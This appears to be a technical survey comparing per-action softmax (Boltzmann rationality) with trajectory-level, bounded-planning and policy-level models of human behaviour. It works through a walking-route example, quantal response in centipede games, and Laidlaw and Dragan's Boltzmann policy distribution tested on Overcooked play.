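# Bounded-planning and policy-level alternatives to per-action softmax models of human behaviour

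## What per-action softmax assumes about a person

A model of human behaviour has to specify what a person wants, usually as a numerical reward, and how the person turns those wants into actions. Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and cognitive science use such models to predict actions from a known reward and to infer the reward from observed actions, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. For both uses, the model has to allow for mistakes, because people rarely take the best available action at every step. The usual approach is per-action softmax, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that a person picks each action at random but picks better ones exponentially more often. The alternatives attribute mistakes to the person's whole way of acting (the Boltzmann policy distribution), to planning that stops after a few steps, or to a trade-off between reward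 and mental effort.

### A small task and the formula

A woman walks to work each morning. From home she can follow the main road, which takes 12 minutes to reach the office, or enter the park and reach a fork after 4 minutes. From the fork she can get to the office in 6 minutes over a bridge or in 8 along a lakeside path. Home, fork and office are the states of this task, and road, park, bridge and lake are its actions. Each minute of walking reduces her reward by one unit. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process. In this example each action has only one possible outcome, which keeps the arithmetic short.

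A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Its expected return is the average total reward it earns, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Without discounting, the policy "park, then bridge" has an expected return of −10, while tossing a coin at home and again at the fork has one of −11.5. The value of an action, written Q*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. At home, the road has value −12 and the park −10, because the park's value is calculated as if she will then choose the bridge.

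Per-action softmax turns these values into probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)), with the sum running over all actions a′ open in s.

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 she enters the park on half of all mornings, at β = 0.5 on 73%, and at β = 2 on 98%, and the share approaches 100% as β grows. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) points out that β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward. If the walk is measured in seconds instead of minutes, β must be sixty times smaller to describe the same person. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) mentions a self-consistent variant in which the values account for the person's own later mistakes. In this variant, at β = 0.5, the park is worth about −10.5 to her because she would sometimes take the lakeside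 path, and she enters it on 68% of mornings.

Under the formula, a worse action can never be more likely than a better one. For any two actions a and b, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(β [Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)]). If a is worse than b, the bracket is negative, so the ratio cannot exceed one when β is at or above zero. Suppose the woman takes the road, the worse choice, ten mornings running. At β = 0.5 the chance of that is about two in a million. The best-fitting non-negative β is zero, which makes all her options equally likely. A negative β would fit her choice of the road better, but it would also imply that she prefers the lakeside path to the bridge.

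### Single actions and whole trajectories

The name "Boltzmann" also covers a distribution over trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward. With β = 0.5 the two versions give different answers for the walk:

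| Route | Minutes | Per-action softmax | Distribution over trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and bridge | 10 | 53% | 58% |
| Park and lake | 12 | 20% | 21% |
| Main road | 12 | 27% | 21% |

The road and the lakeside route take equally long, but per-action softmax makes the road more likely because the lakeside route depends on two random choices. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the effect with three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. The action-based model gives those two paths 25% each and the other 50%, whereas their own model gives all three the same probability. In the action-based model, the policy with the highest reward may not even be the most probable.

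The distribution over trajectories reduces to a single policy, so it doesn't require the walker to choose whole plans. Routes that begin with the park have a total probability of 79%, and the bridge accounts for 73% of that total. A walker who makes a fresh random choice at each state with these fixed probabilities reproduces the last column of the table exactly. This is the maximum-entropy policy, the most random policy among those with the same expected return. It is itself a softmax, with a "soft" value in place of the best one. The fork's soft value is (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q), which is −5.4 minutes rather than −6 because a second tolerable route adds value. As a result, the strict ordering now holds for trajectories but can fail for first steps. If the park offered only ten separate routes of 13 minutes each, their combined probability would be six times that of the 12-minute road.

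The reduction is exact when actions have deterministic outcomes. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that when outcomes are uncertain, the straightforward calculation averages the exponentials of future values, so one excellent outcome can outweigh many terrible ones. For example, a shortcut from home to the office might take 2 minutes one day in ten and an hour on the other nine. It averages 54 minutes, but at β = 0.5 the calculation gives it the same value as a walk that always takes 6.6 minutes, which ranks it above the 10-minute route through the park and over the bridge. Levine fixes this by taking an ordinary expectation over chance outcomes and keeping the soft maximum for the person's own choices.

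For predicting people, the most important assumption is that the next action depends only on the current state, so earlier actions add no further information. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) derive this from the single-policy form in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, and it also holds for per-action softmax.

### Why softmax: an information cost, and a set of axioms

Softmax is more than a convenient curve. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, obtain it from a person who weighs reward against the cost of departing from a habitual or default distribution p₀. Write U(a) for the value of action a. The person chooses the distribution p that maximises

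Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log [p(a) / p₀(a)].

The second sum is the relative entropy between p and p₀. It is zero when the person simply follows the default and grows as p moves away from it. To find the maximum, define p*(a) = p₀(a) exp(β U(a)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for U(a) and substituting it above turns the objective into

(1/β) log Z − (1/β) Σ p(a) log [p(a) / p*(a)].

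The first term does not depend on p. The sum in the second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best choice. With a uniform default, p* is ordinary softmax.

In the walk, with a coin toss as default and β = 0.5, choosing the park 73% of the time saves 0.46 minutes on average, with a penalty equivalent to 0.22 minutes for departing from the default. Choosing the park every morning would save a full minute but raise the penalty to 1.39, so the extra precision is not worthwhile. As β grows, the penalty approaches zero and thelower-time route is chosen almost always; at β = 0, she stays with the default. Ortega and Braun also relate β to the number of options a person samples before keeping the best one found.

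In this derivation, a worse action can be more likely than a better one if the default p₀ is not uniform, because a strong enough habit outweighs a small difference in value. The standard form leaves out p₀, so a better action is always more likely. The cost term depends only on how far p moves from p₀ and excludes the work of calculating U(a), however long that takes. Ortega and Braun leave the relation to the time and memory that algorithms use to future work.

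Pitis defends softmax from axioms. Under the central axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, whatever other actions are available. These ratios multiply when the differences add, and with three or more actions the exponential is the only increasing function with this property. Companion axioms about the value of having a choice yield the entropy term. Pitis offers softmax as a rule for designing agents and explicitly not as a description of human choice. He also names its main weakness, which is how it handles near-duplicate options. If the two pavements of the main road are counted as separate actions, the probability of taking the road rises from 27% to 42% at β = 0.5, although the walk is the same.

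### Three assumptions about the person

Per-action softmax assumes **complete planning**, because Q* includes the value of the best continuation from every state that an action might lead to. Calculating this takes one comparison for the walk. For most chess positions, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) observe in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* that neither people nor chess engines can work out the result under best play. Even if softmax describes only the pattern of choices and nobody has to carry out the calculation, the pattern must still centre on the calculation's result. A walker who never looks past the fork can therefore appear in the model only as a noisy version of one who does. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) loosens the assumption by replacing the true value with the learner's current estimate, provided that the estimate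 converges to the true value.

**Error rates depend only on the actions' values.** Two decisions with the same action values get the same error rate, even if the better action is obvious in one and easy to miss in the other. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be fastest. Under softmax, this is either a random error or a sign that the person dislikes bicycles.

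Chess endgames offer a check on softmax, because computers have completely solved positions with at most six pieces. Anderson and colleagues took 24.6 million such positions from amateur games online and 880,000 from top tournaments, and counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result under best play. In a balanced sample of the amateur games, where guessing scores 50%, the share of available moves that were blunders predicted with 73% accuracy whether the player would blunder. The players' ratings alone reached 55% and the time left 53%. Difficulty therefore predicted blunders better than skill did, which is consistent with softmax, because softmax also puts more total probability on errors when there are more errors to make. A softmax-like rule fits the overall curve relating the blunder rate to the share of blunders well, with each sound move about 15 times as likely as each blunder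 among the amateurs and about 100 times as likely among the tournament players.

Comparisons that hold the number of bad moves fixed are more informative. In positions with only one sound move, players blundered more often when the opponent's correct reply to the blunder was harder to find. This suggests that people overlook errors whose refutation is hard to see, though softmax could also explain it, because a mistake that the opponent will probably miss does less harm in practice. Softmax has more trouble with a handful of frequently recurring positions in which stronger players blundered more than weaker ones. In the examples, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so there was nothing to gain by gambling. If a higher rating means a higher β, softmax requires the error rate to fall as rating rises in every one of these positions. These cases show that something other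 than how much a mistake loses affects errors, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

**Independence over time.** Economists derive the softmax formula in a different way that makes this assumption explicit. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) describes an agent who adds a random shock to the value of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The agent's choices follow softmax if the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve.

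People often repeat the same suboptimal choice, whereas per-action softmax treats errors as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan describe a commuter who takes the longer route A four days in a row. With the reward known and fixed, the Boltzmann model still confidently predicts the shorter route B on the fifth day. They attribute such repetition to causes such as stable biases, muscle memory and limited computation. They call it systematic suboptimality, meaning departures from the best behaviour that persist where independent errors would average out. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes the same criticism of learning rewards from people's ratings of AI outputs, where a fixed β treats bias as uniform noise. Adding yesterday's route to the state does not fix the model, because that route does not affect future rewards and every Q* stays the same. One could add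 a reward for repetition, but the model would then represent the habit as something the person wants.

### Measures of fit and kinds of test

Comparisons of human models often use two measures. Cross-entropy is the average of −log P(a | s) over the actions people actually took, and lower is better. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the option the model ranks first is the true one. Overconfidence can raise a model's cross-entropy without changing its top-1 accuracy. If the woman enters the park on seven mornings out of ten, softmax has a top-1 accuracy of 70% at every β above zero, because it always ranks the park first. Its cross-entropy is 0.61 at β = 0.5, but at β = 2 the model is overconfident and its cross-entropy is 1.22, which is worse than the 0.69 for a coin toss.

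Ziebart and colleagues used both sorts of measure on real drivers. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and tested the models on 7,403 withheld trips, giving each model the start and destination. The most likely route under per-action softmax shared 77.3% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 78.8% under the distribution over trajectories. The average log probability of the real routes rose from −7.91 to −6.85, which makes a real route nearly three times as probable. Part of this gain in probability may be an artefact, because they trained their own model within a limited class of reasonably good paths, and a model that spreads its probability over fewer routes gives more to each.

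Models of human behaviour can be tested on how well they recover people's goals, as well as on how well they predict actions. Cundy and Filan tested goal recovery with players of Wikispeedia, a game of reaching a target Wikipedia article by clicking links. The model infers the target from the player's clicks, and its answer is checked against the recorded target. Allowing for players who plan in larger chunks than single clicks raised the accuracy considerably. A model that predicts actions well can still get the goals wrong. Van der Laan and colleagues show that if the reward is set to the logarithm of a person's action probabilities, softmax reproduces the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person really wanted.

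The third kind of test measures how well a model matches people's judgments of others' goals. Because the data are observers' opinions, a model that reproduces the observers' misconceptions will score well. In a related comparison from the chess study, about errors rather than goals, Anderson and colleagues showed 720 volunteers pairs of positions and asked in which of the two the player had blundered. The volunteers were right 69% of the time, against 79% for the algorithm, and their guesses were harder to predict than the blunders.

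## Putting the noise on whole policies

If a commuter takes the longer road on four mornings, per-action softmax treats the choices as four unrelated mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan's model, the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD), attributes all four to the commuter's policy. It assumes that each person's policy is drawn at random once and governs everything they do, with better policies exponentially more likely to be drawn.

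### The definition and the prediction rule

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. Write μ(π) for the base distribution, which gives the weight of each policy before reward has any influence. The BPD has the density

p(π) ∝ μ(π) exp(β J(π)).

This resembles the distribution over trajectories, but a policy also covers what the person would do in states they may never reach. Because J(π) already averages over chance outcomes, one very lucky outcome cannot outweigh many bad ones, as it could with trajectories in uncertain environments.

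An observer sees actions and has to infer the policy from them. After the actions a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ in the states s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, Bayes' rule gives

p(π | history) ∝ μ(π) exp(β J(π)) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁).

The transition probabilities of the environment drop out, since they are the same under every policy. To predict the next action, the observer averages over the policies that remain plausible:

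P(aₜ | history) = ∫ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(π | history) dπ.

Softmax with a known reward and β gives only one policy, so there are no other policies to average over. Under the BPD, a person's actions are still independent for anyone who knows the policy. An observer who doesn't know it can use earlier actions to predict later ones, just as a gambler can use earlier tosses of a bent coin to predict later tosses.

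### A commuter with two routes

Suppose that route B is worth 1 more than route A and that β = 2. Softmax gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, every morning. For the BPD, a policy is a single number p, the commuter's probability of taking A. Its expected return, measured from that of always taking B, is −p. With the base distribution that Laidlaw and Dragan use, the density is

f(p) ∝ p^(α−1) (1−p)^(α−1) e^(−2p),

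where α controls how consistent people tend to be. Each morning on A multiplies the density by p, and each morning on B by 1 − p. After k mornings on A and none on B, the predicted probability of A is therefore

∫ p^(k+1) f(p) dp / ∫ p^k f(p) dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For α = 1 and k = 0, this is 0.1485/0.4323, or 34%. Numerical integration gives the following predictions:

| Mornings on A so far | Softmax | BPD, α = 0.2 | BPD, α = 1 |
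|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 20% | 34% |
| 1 | 12% | 71% | 54% |
| 2 | 12% | 85% | 66% |
| 3 | 12% | 91% | 74% |
| 4 | 12% | 93% | 79% |

Softmax gives a probability of about one in 5,000 to someone taking A four mornings in a row. The BPD gives the same run 11% when α = 0.2 and 9% when α = 1. Its predictions also change after good choices. With α = 0.2, a first morning on B lowers the predicted probability of A from 20% to 7%.

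The columns also differ before any evidence comes in, so the same β describes different people in the two models. With α = 1, the BPD would need a β of about 8.4 to match softmax's 12% on the first morning, and four mornings on A would then raise its prediction to only 54%. The BPD's prediction also depends on the length of the task. If the return in the table covered ten mornings instead of one, the exponent would be −20p, and with α = 1 the prediction would start at 5% and reach 25% after four mornings on A. Softmax would stay at 12%, because Q* already assumes the best choice on every later morning.

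A softmax model can also learn from past actions if the observer is unsure of β. *Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Rampal and Stragliotto, 2023) presents such a model for games played in turns. Players differ in skill, meaning how strongly they respond to payoffs, and revise their beliefs about their opponents' skill. This would help only partly with the commuter, because the predicted probability of A could never rise above 50%.

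The BPD ignores the order of events. It predicts route A with the same probability, about 45% when α = 0.2, whether a commuter took A for four mornings and then B for four, or B first and then A. It therefore makes the same prediction for a commuter who has just discovered the better route as for one who has just abandoned it. The model describes a stable habit, so a modeller who wanted to represent learning or fatigue would have to include them in the definition of the state.

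### The base distribution

Policies form a continuous space, so "proportional to exp(βJ)" has no meaning until someone specifies how much weight each region has to begin with. Weighting all policies equally does not settle the matter, because equality depends on the scale. A distribution that is uniform in the probability p is not uniform in the odds p/(1−p) or in their logarithm. Economists meet a similar difficulty in auctions where bidders' private values and bids both vary continuously, so that a strategy is a function from values to bids. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) notes that a softmax-like rule over such strategies "is not even well-defined" unless it applies separately to each type of bidder or at each decision.

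Laidlaw and Dragan give each state its own Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one, and treat the states as independent. The density at a state s is proportional to the product of π(a | s)^(α−1) over all the actions a. The concentration α works as follows:

- At α = 1, all lists of action probabilities are equally likely.
- Below 1, the weight moves towards policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, though the base does not favour any particular action.
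- Above 1, the weight moves towards policies that choose almost evenly.

If the two routes were equally good, the predicted probability of A after k mornings on A out of n would be (k + α)/(n + 2α), as though the observer had already seen α mornings on each route. One morning on A would give 86% for α = 0.2 and 67% for α = 1. The reward lowers these figures to the 71% and 54% in the table. After four mornings on A, it lowers them less, from 95% to 93% and from 83% to 79%.

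As α approaches zero, only people who always take A or always take B remain. The first prediction is then softmax's 12%, and one morning on A raises it to 100%. As α grows large, everyone becomes equally likely to take A or B each morning, and the prediction stays at 50% whatever the commuter does. So α affects the first prediction as well as the speed of learning, and data that show only average choice frequencies are not enough to separate α from β.

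The base also has the same problem as softmax with near-duplicate options. If the two pavements of route A count as separate actions, the first prediction for A rises from 20% to 36% at α = 0.2.

A modeller who was free to pick any base distribution could fit almost anything. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok made the same point about economists' models of noisy play, which can fit any behaviour if the random disturbances to payoffs may follow any distribution. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) reply that applied work assumes the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, and that this already rules out much behaviour. The symmetric Dirichlet restricts the BPD in a similar way, because it treats all actions alike and leaves only one number, α, to choose. That number still affects accuracy: Laidlaw and Dragan predicted recorded human play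 of the cooking game Overcooked better with α = 0.2 than with α = 1. When they kept the base distribution but dropped the reward, they predicted every action poorly except standing still.

### How evidence travels between states

Laidlaw and Dragan motivate the BPD by observing that people repeat the same action in the same state and take similar actions in similar states. The commuter's repeated choice is an example of the first pattern. The second is harder for the model to capture because the Dirichlet base treats states as independent, so an action observed in one state can inform predictions in another only through the return.

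The walk to work from home, by the main road or through the park, has two decisions. Let q be the woman's probability of entering the park, and r her probability of taking the bridge once she is at the fork. Her expected return is

J = −12 + 2qr,

because she saves two minutes only if she does both. At β = 0.5, the BPD multiplies the base by e^(qr). If the return were instead a sum of one term in q and another in r, the exponential would split into two factors, and her choice at home would carry no information about the fork.

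The calculation is easiest as α approaches zero, when only four policies remain. "Park, bridge" has weight e, and "park, lake", "road, bridge" and "road, lake" each have weight 1. Before any observation, the probability that she would take the bridge at the fork is (e + 1)/(e + 3), or 65%. It rises to 73% if she enters the park. It falls to 50% if she takes the road, because she never reaches the fork and her choice there doesn't affect her return. With α = 1, the link between her first choice and her choice at the fork is much weaker, and the three probabilities are 55%, 56% and 53%. Laidlaw and Dragan found the same pattern in Overcooked, where past actions gave more information about later ones at lower values of α.

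Observing one action therefore changes the prediction for another only if the two combine to affect the return, regardless of how similar the states are. Suppose a commuter chooses between A and B in the morning and again in the evening. His total return is the sum of a morning term and an evening term, so under the exact model, seeing him choose A on four mornings leaves the predicted chance of A on his first evening at 20%. Most people would guess higher, assuming that he likes A or doesn't know about B. Laidlaw and Dragan's small grid world, where an agent walks round an obstacle to fetch apples and carry them back, has a similar structure. They approximated the BPD there with a neural network that has two random inputs. After training, one input controlled the agent's direction on the way out and the other its direction on the way back. The steps within each leg are connected through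 the return, because an agent that starts to the right and then turns back wastes time.

A base distribution that linked similar states would let habits carry over from morning to evening. But the modeller would have to specify which states are similar, which would require either data on people or a theory of their habits. The independent base avoids this requirement but misses some regularities.

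### People far from the best policy

Both the BPD and softmax assume that people are probably close to optimal, and Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that both may work poorly for someone who is very far from it. In the BPD, evidence can overcome this assumption, but more is needed the further someone falls short of optimal.

Two commuters might have policies with equal weight in the base, where one always takes A and the other takes B but slips to A one morning in ten. Each morning on A multiplies the odds of the first policy relative to the second by ten. If A is worth 5 less than B and β = 2, the initial odds against the first policy are e⁹ to one, or about 8,100 to one, and four mornings on A are enough to overturn them. If A is worth 20 less, it takes sixteen. In a longer task, the losses from all the states add up in the same exponent, so the policy of a beginner who does many things badly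 can start with a negligible probability. The inference also requires repeated observations of the same states, or of others that the return links to them, and a short or varied task may not provide enough.

### Strategies and moves in game theory

Economists had drawn much the same distinction in the 1990s. Their term "quantal response" covers any rule under which people choose better options more often without always choosing the best. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses this way and has correct beliefs about how often the others err. The most common version uses softmax, with β as the precision of the players' choices.

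Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's original 1995 model applies to the normal form of a game, in which each player chooses a whole strategy, specifying a move for every situation that might come up. The probability of choosing a strategy is proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff). In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), they moved the noise to each individual decision. They call this version agent quantal response equilibrium because, as Goeree and colleagues explain, it treats a player's later decisions as those of a separate noisy agent.

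For one person with no opponents, the agent version is the self-consistent softmax that allows for later mistakes. The normal-form version is the BPD in the limit where α approaches zero and all policies are deterministic, with one difference. A player in the normal form draws a new strategy each time the game begins, whereas a person in the BPD keeps the same policy for as long as the model is applied to her.

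In the walk, the normal-form rule at β = 0.5 gives "park, bridge" 48%, "park, lake" 17% and the road 35%. The road's share is high because two strategies include it, differing only in what the woman would do at a fork she never reaches. Merging these two lowers the road to 21% and raises "park, bridge" to 58%, the same figures as for the distribution over trajectories. Game theorists call the strategies that remain after merging reduced strategies. Merging would not change how a perfectly rational player behaves.

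Putting noise on strategies also changes how much a late mistake matters. The standard illustration is the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of the money, which ends the game, or to pass. Passing increases the money but lets the other player take the larger share. In the four-move version that Goeree and colleagues describe, the second player makes the last move and gets 320 cents for taking or 160 for passing. Perfectly rational players would reason backwards from there and end the game at the first move. In McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiment, players took on only 7% of first moves, and on 38%, 64% and 75% of the second, third and fourth moves that they reached.

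At the last move, passing costs the second player 160 cents. With β at 0.01 per cent, softmax at that move predicts that he takes 83% of the time. If he instead chooses a whole strategy in advance, he has to allow for the chance that the first player passes twice, which at the observed rates is 93% × 36%, or about a third. Planning to pass at the end then has an expected cost of only 54 cents, and among the strategies that pass at his first move, he chooses one that takes at his second just 63% of the time. Late mistakes become more common because their expected cost is lower when he chooses in advance. They also make earlier passing more attractive, so strategy-level noise generally predicts longer games.

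### An experiment with both formats

In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 192 participants at two Californian universities play six centipede games of six moves each, in three formats. In the first, players moved in turn. In the second, they chose in advance whether to stop or continue at each of their three decisions, which makes eight possible strategies. In the third, they picked one of four reduced strategies: stop at the first, second or third opportunity, or never. The payoffs were the same across formats, and standard game theory predicts an immediate stop in all of them.

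The games lasted slightly longer with reduced strategies, ending on average at stage 4.00, compared with 3.86 in each of the other two formats (a game in which nobody stopped counts as 7). Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.044 and 0.025). Quantal response predicts longer games with reduced strategies because a player who chooses completely at random stops at the first opportunity half the time when moving in turn or using full strategies, but only a quarter of the time with four reduced strategies.

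The comparison between moving in turn and choosing full strategies tests more directly where the noise lies, because the two formats offer the same plans. Here the discounted cost of late mistakes should make the full-strategy games last longer. They lasted significantly longer in one of the six games, and the averages over all six were practically equal. Participants always played the move-in-turn format last, so practice may have hidden or created some of the difference. The experiment mainly shows that how options are grouped changes behaviour. It provides little evidence that people make different errors when they commit to a plan than when they decide as they go.

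The dynamic cognitive hierarchy, a rival theory, explains the near-equality better. In it, the least sophisticated players choose at random among the options offered, and everyone else responds to opponents they believe are less sophisticated than themselves. The theory predicts longer games with reduced strategies and no difference between the other formats. However, it was wrong about which games would show the largest effects. On the pooled data, agent quantal response fitted much better than the hierarchy alone, with a log-likelihood of −3,986 against −4,270, and a hybrid of the two reached −3,927. The noise therefore improves the fit, although its best-fitting precision varied, from 0.013 when participants moved in turn to 0.015 with reduced strategies and 0.019 with full ones.

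Earlier experiments are also divided. Hu and colleagues cite a survey by Brandts and Charness of 29 comparisons, across many kinds of games, between playing move by move and stating a strategy in advance. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine had mixed results. McKelvey and Palfrey report that the agent version correctly predicts some differences that Schotter and colleagues found in 1994 between games with the same strategies and payoffs but a different order of moves.

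None of these comparisons tests the BPD's central claim that a person's mistakes persist. No decision comes up twice within a centipede game, and Hu and colleagues' participants played each game only once in each format. In *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form* (Nagel and Tang, 1998), subjects played 100 times, but the study was designed to examine learning and paired them with randomly chosen opponents, so a player who repeated a strategy may have been responding to what the opponents did. A cleaner test needs people to return to the same states many times under a known, fixed reward, as they do within a few minutes in Overcooked.

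## How the Boltzmann policy distribution is computed and how it did in Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings of human play to compare the BPD with softmax, but they first needed a way to compute the BPD. The commuter's policy was a single number, whereas a policy for Overcooked has six action probabilities for every possible arrangement of players, ingredients and dishes.

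### A network that produces policies

A neural network approximates the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD). It takes the current state s and a list of random numbers z, and returns a probability for each action. The numbers in z are drawn from a standard normal distribution and stay fixed for the whole game, so each draw gives a complete policy for one simulated person. Because the same z is used in every state, the network can link what a person does in one place to what they do in another. Two random numbers were enough for the apple-picking grid world, while Overcooked took 1,000.

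Write q for the distribution over policies that the network produces. Training should make q match the BPD, with relative entropy as the measure of mismatch. Inserting the BPD's density turns this into the task of maximising

E[β J(π)] + H(q),

where E is the average over policies drawn from q and H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how varied those policies are. The BPD's normalising constant drops out, so nobody has to calculate it. With the return alone, the network could ignore z and produce the same best policy every time. The entropy term prevents this.

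The entropy is hard to calculate. Drawing a policy from the network is easy, but working out how probable that policy was is not. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore rewrite the entropy as a constant minus the relative entropy D between q and the normalised base distribution, p_base. The objective becomes

E[β J(π)] − D(q ‖ p_base).

Ortega and Braun derived softmax from the same trade-off, with single actions in place of policies and a default distribution in place of the base.

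A second network, the discriminator, estimates D. It gives each policy a score d(π), and its training minimises

E_q[log(1 + exp(−d(π)))] + E_base[log(1 + exp(d(π)))].

This sum is small when policies from q get high scores and policies from the base get low ones. The best score for a policy π satisfies exp(d(π)) = q(π) / p_base(π), so a policy that is 20 times as common in q as in the base should score log 20, or about 3.0. The average of these best scores over q is D.

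The policy network can then maximise the average of βJ(π) − d(π). In Overcooked β was 10, so a policy with a score d(π) of 3.0 needs a J(π) 0.3 higher than a policy with a score of zero for the two to have the same value of βJ(π) − d(π). At the optimum, βJ(π) − log[q(π) / p_base(π)] is the same for every policy. Rearranging gives q(π) ∝ p_base(π) exp(βJ(π)), which is the definition of the BPD.

The two networks train together. In each round, a batch of policies plays the game. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the policy network towards actions that led to higher returns, while ordinary calculus gives the adjustment that lowers the discriminator's scores. In Laidlaw and Dragan's published code, each Overcooked round used 250 draws of z and 100,000 time steps, enough for one 400-step game per draw. The paper lists 500 rounds, or 50 million steps, which would take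 about 87 days of continuous play at the game's normal speed. The example command in the code sets 2,000 rounds, so it is not entirely clear how much training was done.

The result only approximates the BPD because the method takes several shortcuts. The discriminator classifies a policy from only ten states and the actions taken in them, because longer samples made the two sources too easy to tell apart and training became unstable. Ten actions can reveal only part of the difference between q and the base, so the penalty is probably too small and the simulated people less varied than they should be. Using relative entropy also tends to reduce variety, because it penalises the network heavily for producing policies that are improbable under the BPD but only lightly for leaving out some of the probable ones.

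Overcooked also has two players, while the BPD describes one. Laidlaw and Dragan use a single network for both players and give them the same z in each game. Each simulated person therefore has a partner with the same habits, whereas two real players may have habits that clash. The return measures how well the shared habits work together.

### Updating on a person's actions

To predict a player's next action, an observer has to average over the values of z that fit the player's actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two methods of doing this.

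Variational inference replaces the exact posterior over z with a simpler distribution, here a separate normal curve for each of the 1,000 numbers. The method adjusts the means and widths of the curves to maximise the expected log-probability of the observed actions minus the relative entropy between the new curves and the original ones. Subtracting the relative entropy keeps the curves close to the originals unless moving them makes the observed actions sufficiently more probable. To make a prediction, the observer draws several values of z from the curves and averages the network's action probabilities. Each update starts from the previous one, and one small adjustment per time step was enough.

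The method is still slow, and its independent normal curves are too simple for some posteriors. Suppose a player's actions fit two kinds of people, those who go left on both legs of a trip and those who go right on both. With one number for each leg, the posterior has two separate peaks. Independent normal curves must either cover only one peak or spread over both, which also includes people who go left on one leg and right on the other.

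The alternative is to predict actions without computing the posterior. Laidlaw and Dragan drew 50,000 policies from the approximate BPD, played one game with each, and used the records to train a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences. The transformer learned to predict each action from the current state and everything earlier in the game.

The commuter example shows why this works. Among 50,000 simulated commuters with α = 0.2, about 5,500 would take route A on each of the first four mornings, and about 93% of those would take it again on the fifth. A program trained to predict the fifth morning from the first four would learn to give route A a probability of about 93% for these commuters, as the BPD's prediction rule does, without needing any commuter's policy.

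Neither method trains on human recordings. The only human data they use for prediction is the history of the current game. The modeller still needs the reward, a simulator of the game and a good deal of computing time.

### Simulated apple pickers

The first test used simulated people in the apple-picking grid world. Each had a usual direction for the way out and another for the way back. A "consistency" between 0.5 and 1 set how often they followed these directions, and at 0.5 they chose at random on every trip.

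The BPD had a lower cross-entropy than softmax across this range and did particularly well on the most consistent people. The reason for its lead at 0.5 is less obvious, because earlier trips then give no information about the next direction. Laidlaw and Dragan explain that the simulated people always walk straight to their destination, while softmax gives them some chance of turning back at each step. The BPD captures this consistency within a trip.

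Because these people had the kind of habit the BPD is meant to capture, the result is mainly a check that the approximation works and is weak evidence about real behaviour.

### Recorded players in three kitchens

The human data were recordings of pairs of people playing together, which Dragan and other researchers had collected for an earlier study. They covered three layouts: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, where the players have to pass ingredients across a counter that separates them. An episode lasted about 1,200 time steps, or three minutes. At each step, the models had to predict the player's next action from that player's record so far. Since the recordings were made, the game had changed to require a button press to start cooking, so Laidlaw and Dragan inserted that action where needed.

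Laidlaw and Dragan compared the BPD with three other models. A behaviour-cloning model was trained on a separate set of recordings of human play. A self-play policy was trained to score as highly as possible with a copy of itself. The softmax model was the single maximum-entropy policy, whose predictions, like those of per-action softmax, don't depend on a player's earlier actions.

In all three layouts, softmax and the self-play policy predicted no better than random guessing. A uniform guess among six actions has a cross-entropy of log 6, or 1.79. The BPD came close to behaviour cloning with the transformer, but did worse with variational inference. Laidlaw and Dragan show the scores as bar charts.

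For each layout, the paper also shows a recurring state in which a player keeps making the same poor move. The BPD's predictions shift towards that move as evidence builds up, while softmax keeps predicting a different one. These three chosen examples illustrate the mechanism, but they can't establish how much of the overall gain comes from it.

The poor result for softmax depends partly on the choice of β. At β = 0 softmax is a random guess, so a β fitted to the recordings could not have done worse than chance on those recordings and might have done much better. Laidlaw and Dragan instead set the temperature, 1/β, to 0.1 for both models because higher values led to returns near zero. This kept the models independent of human data, as intended. But a shared β does not make the two models equally tolerant of error, as the commuter example showed, and 0.1 may have suited one better than the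 other. The experiment does not show how much of the gap a fitted β would close.

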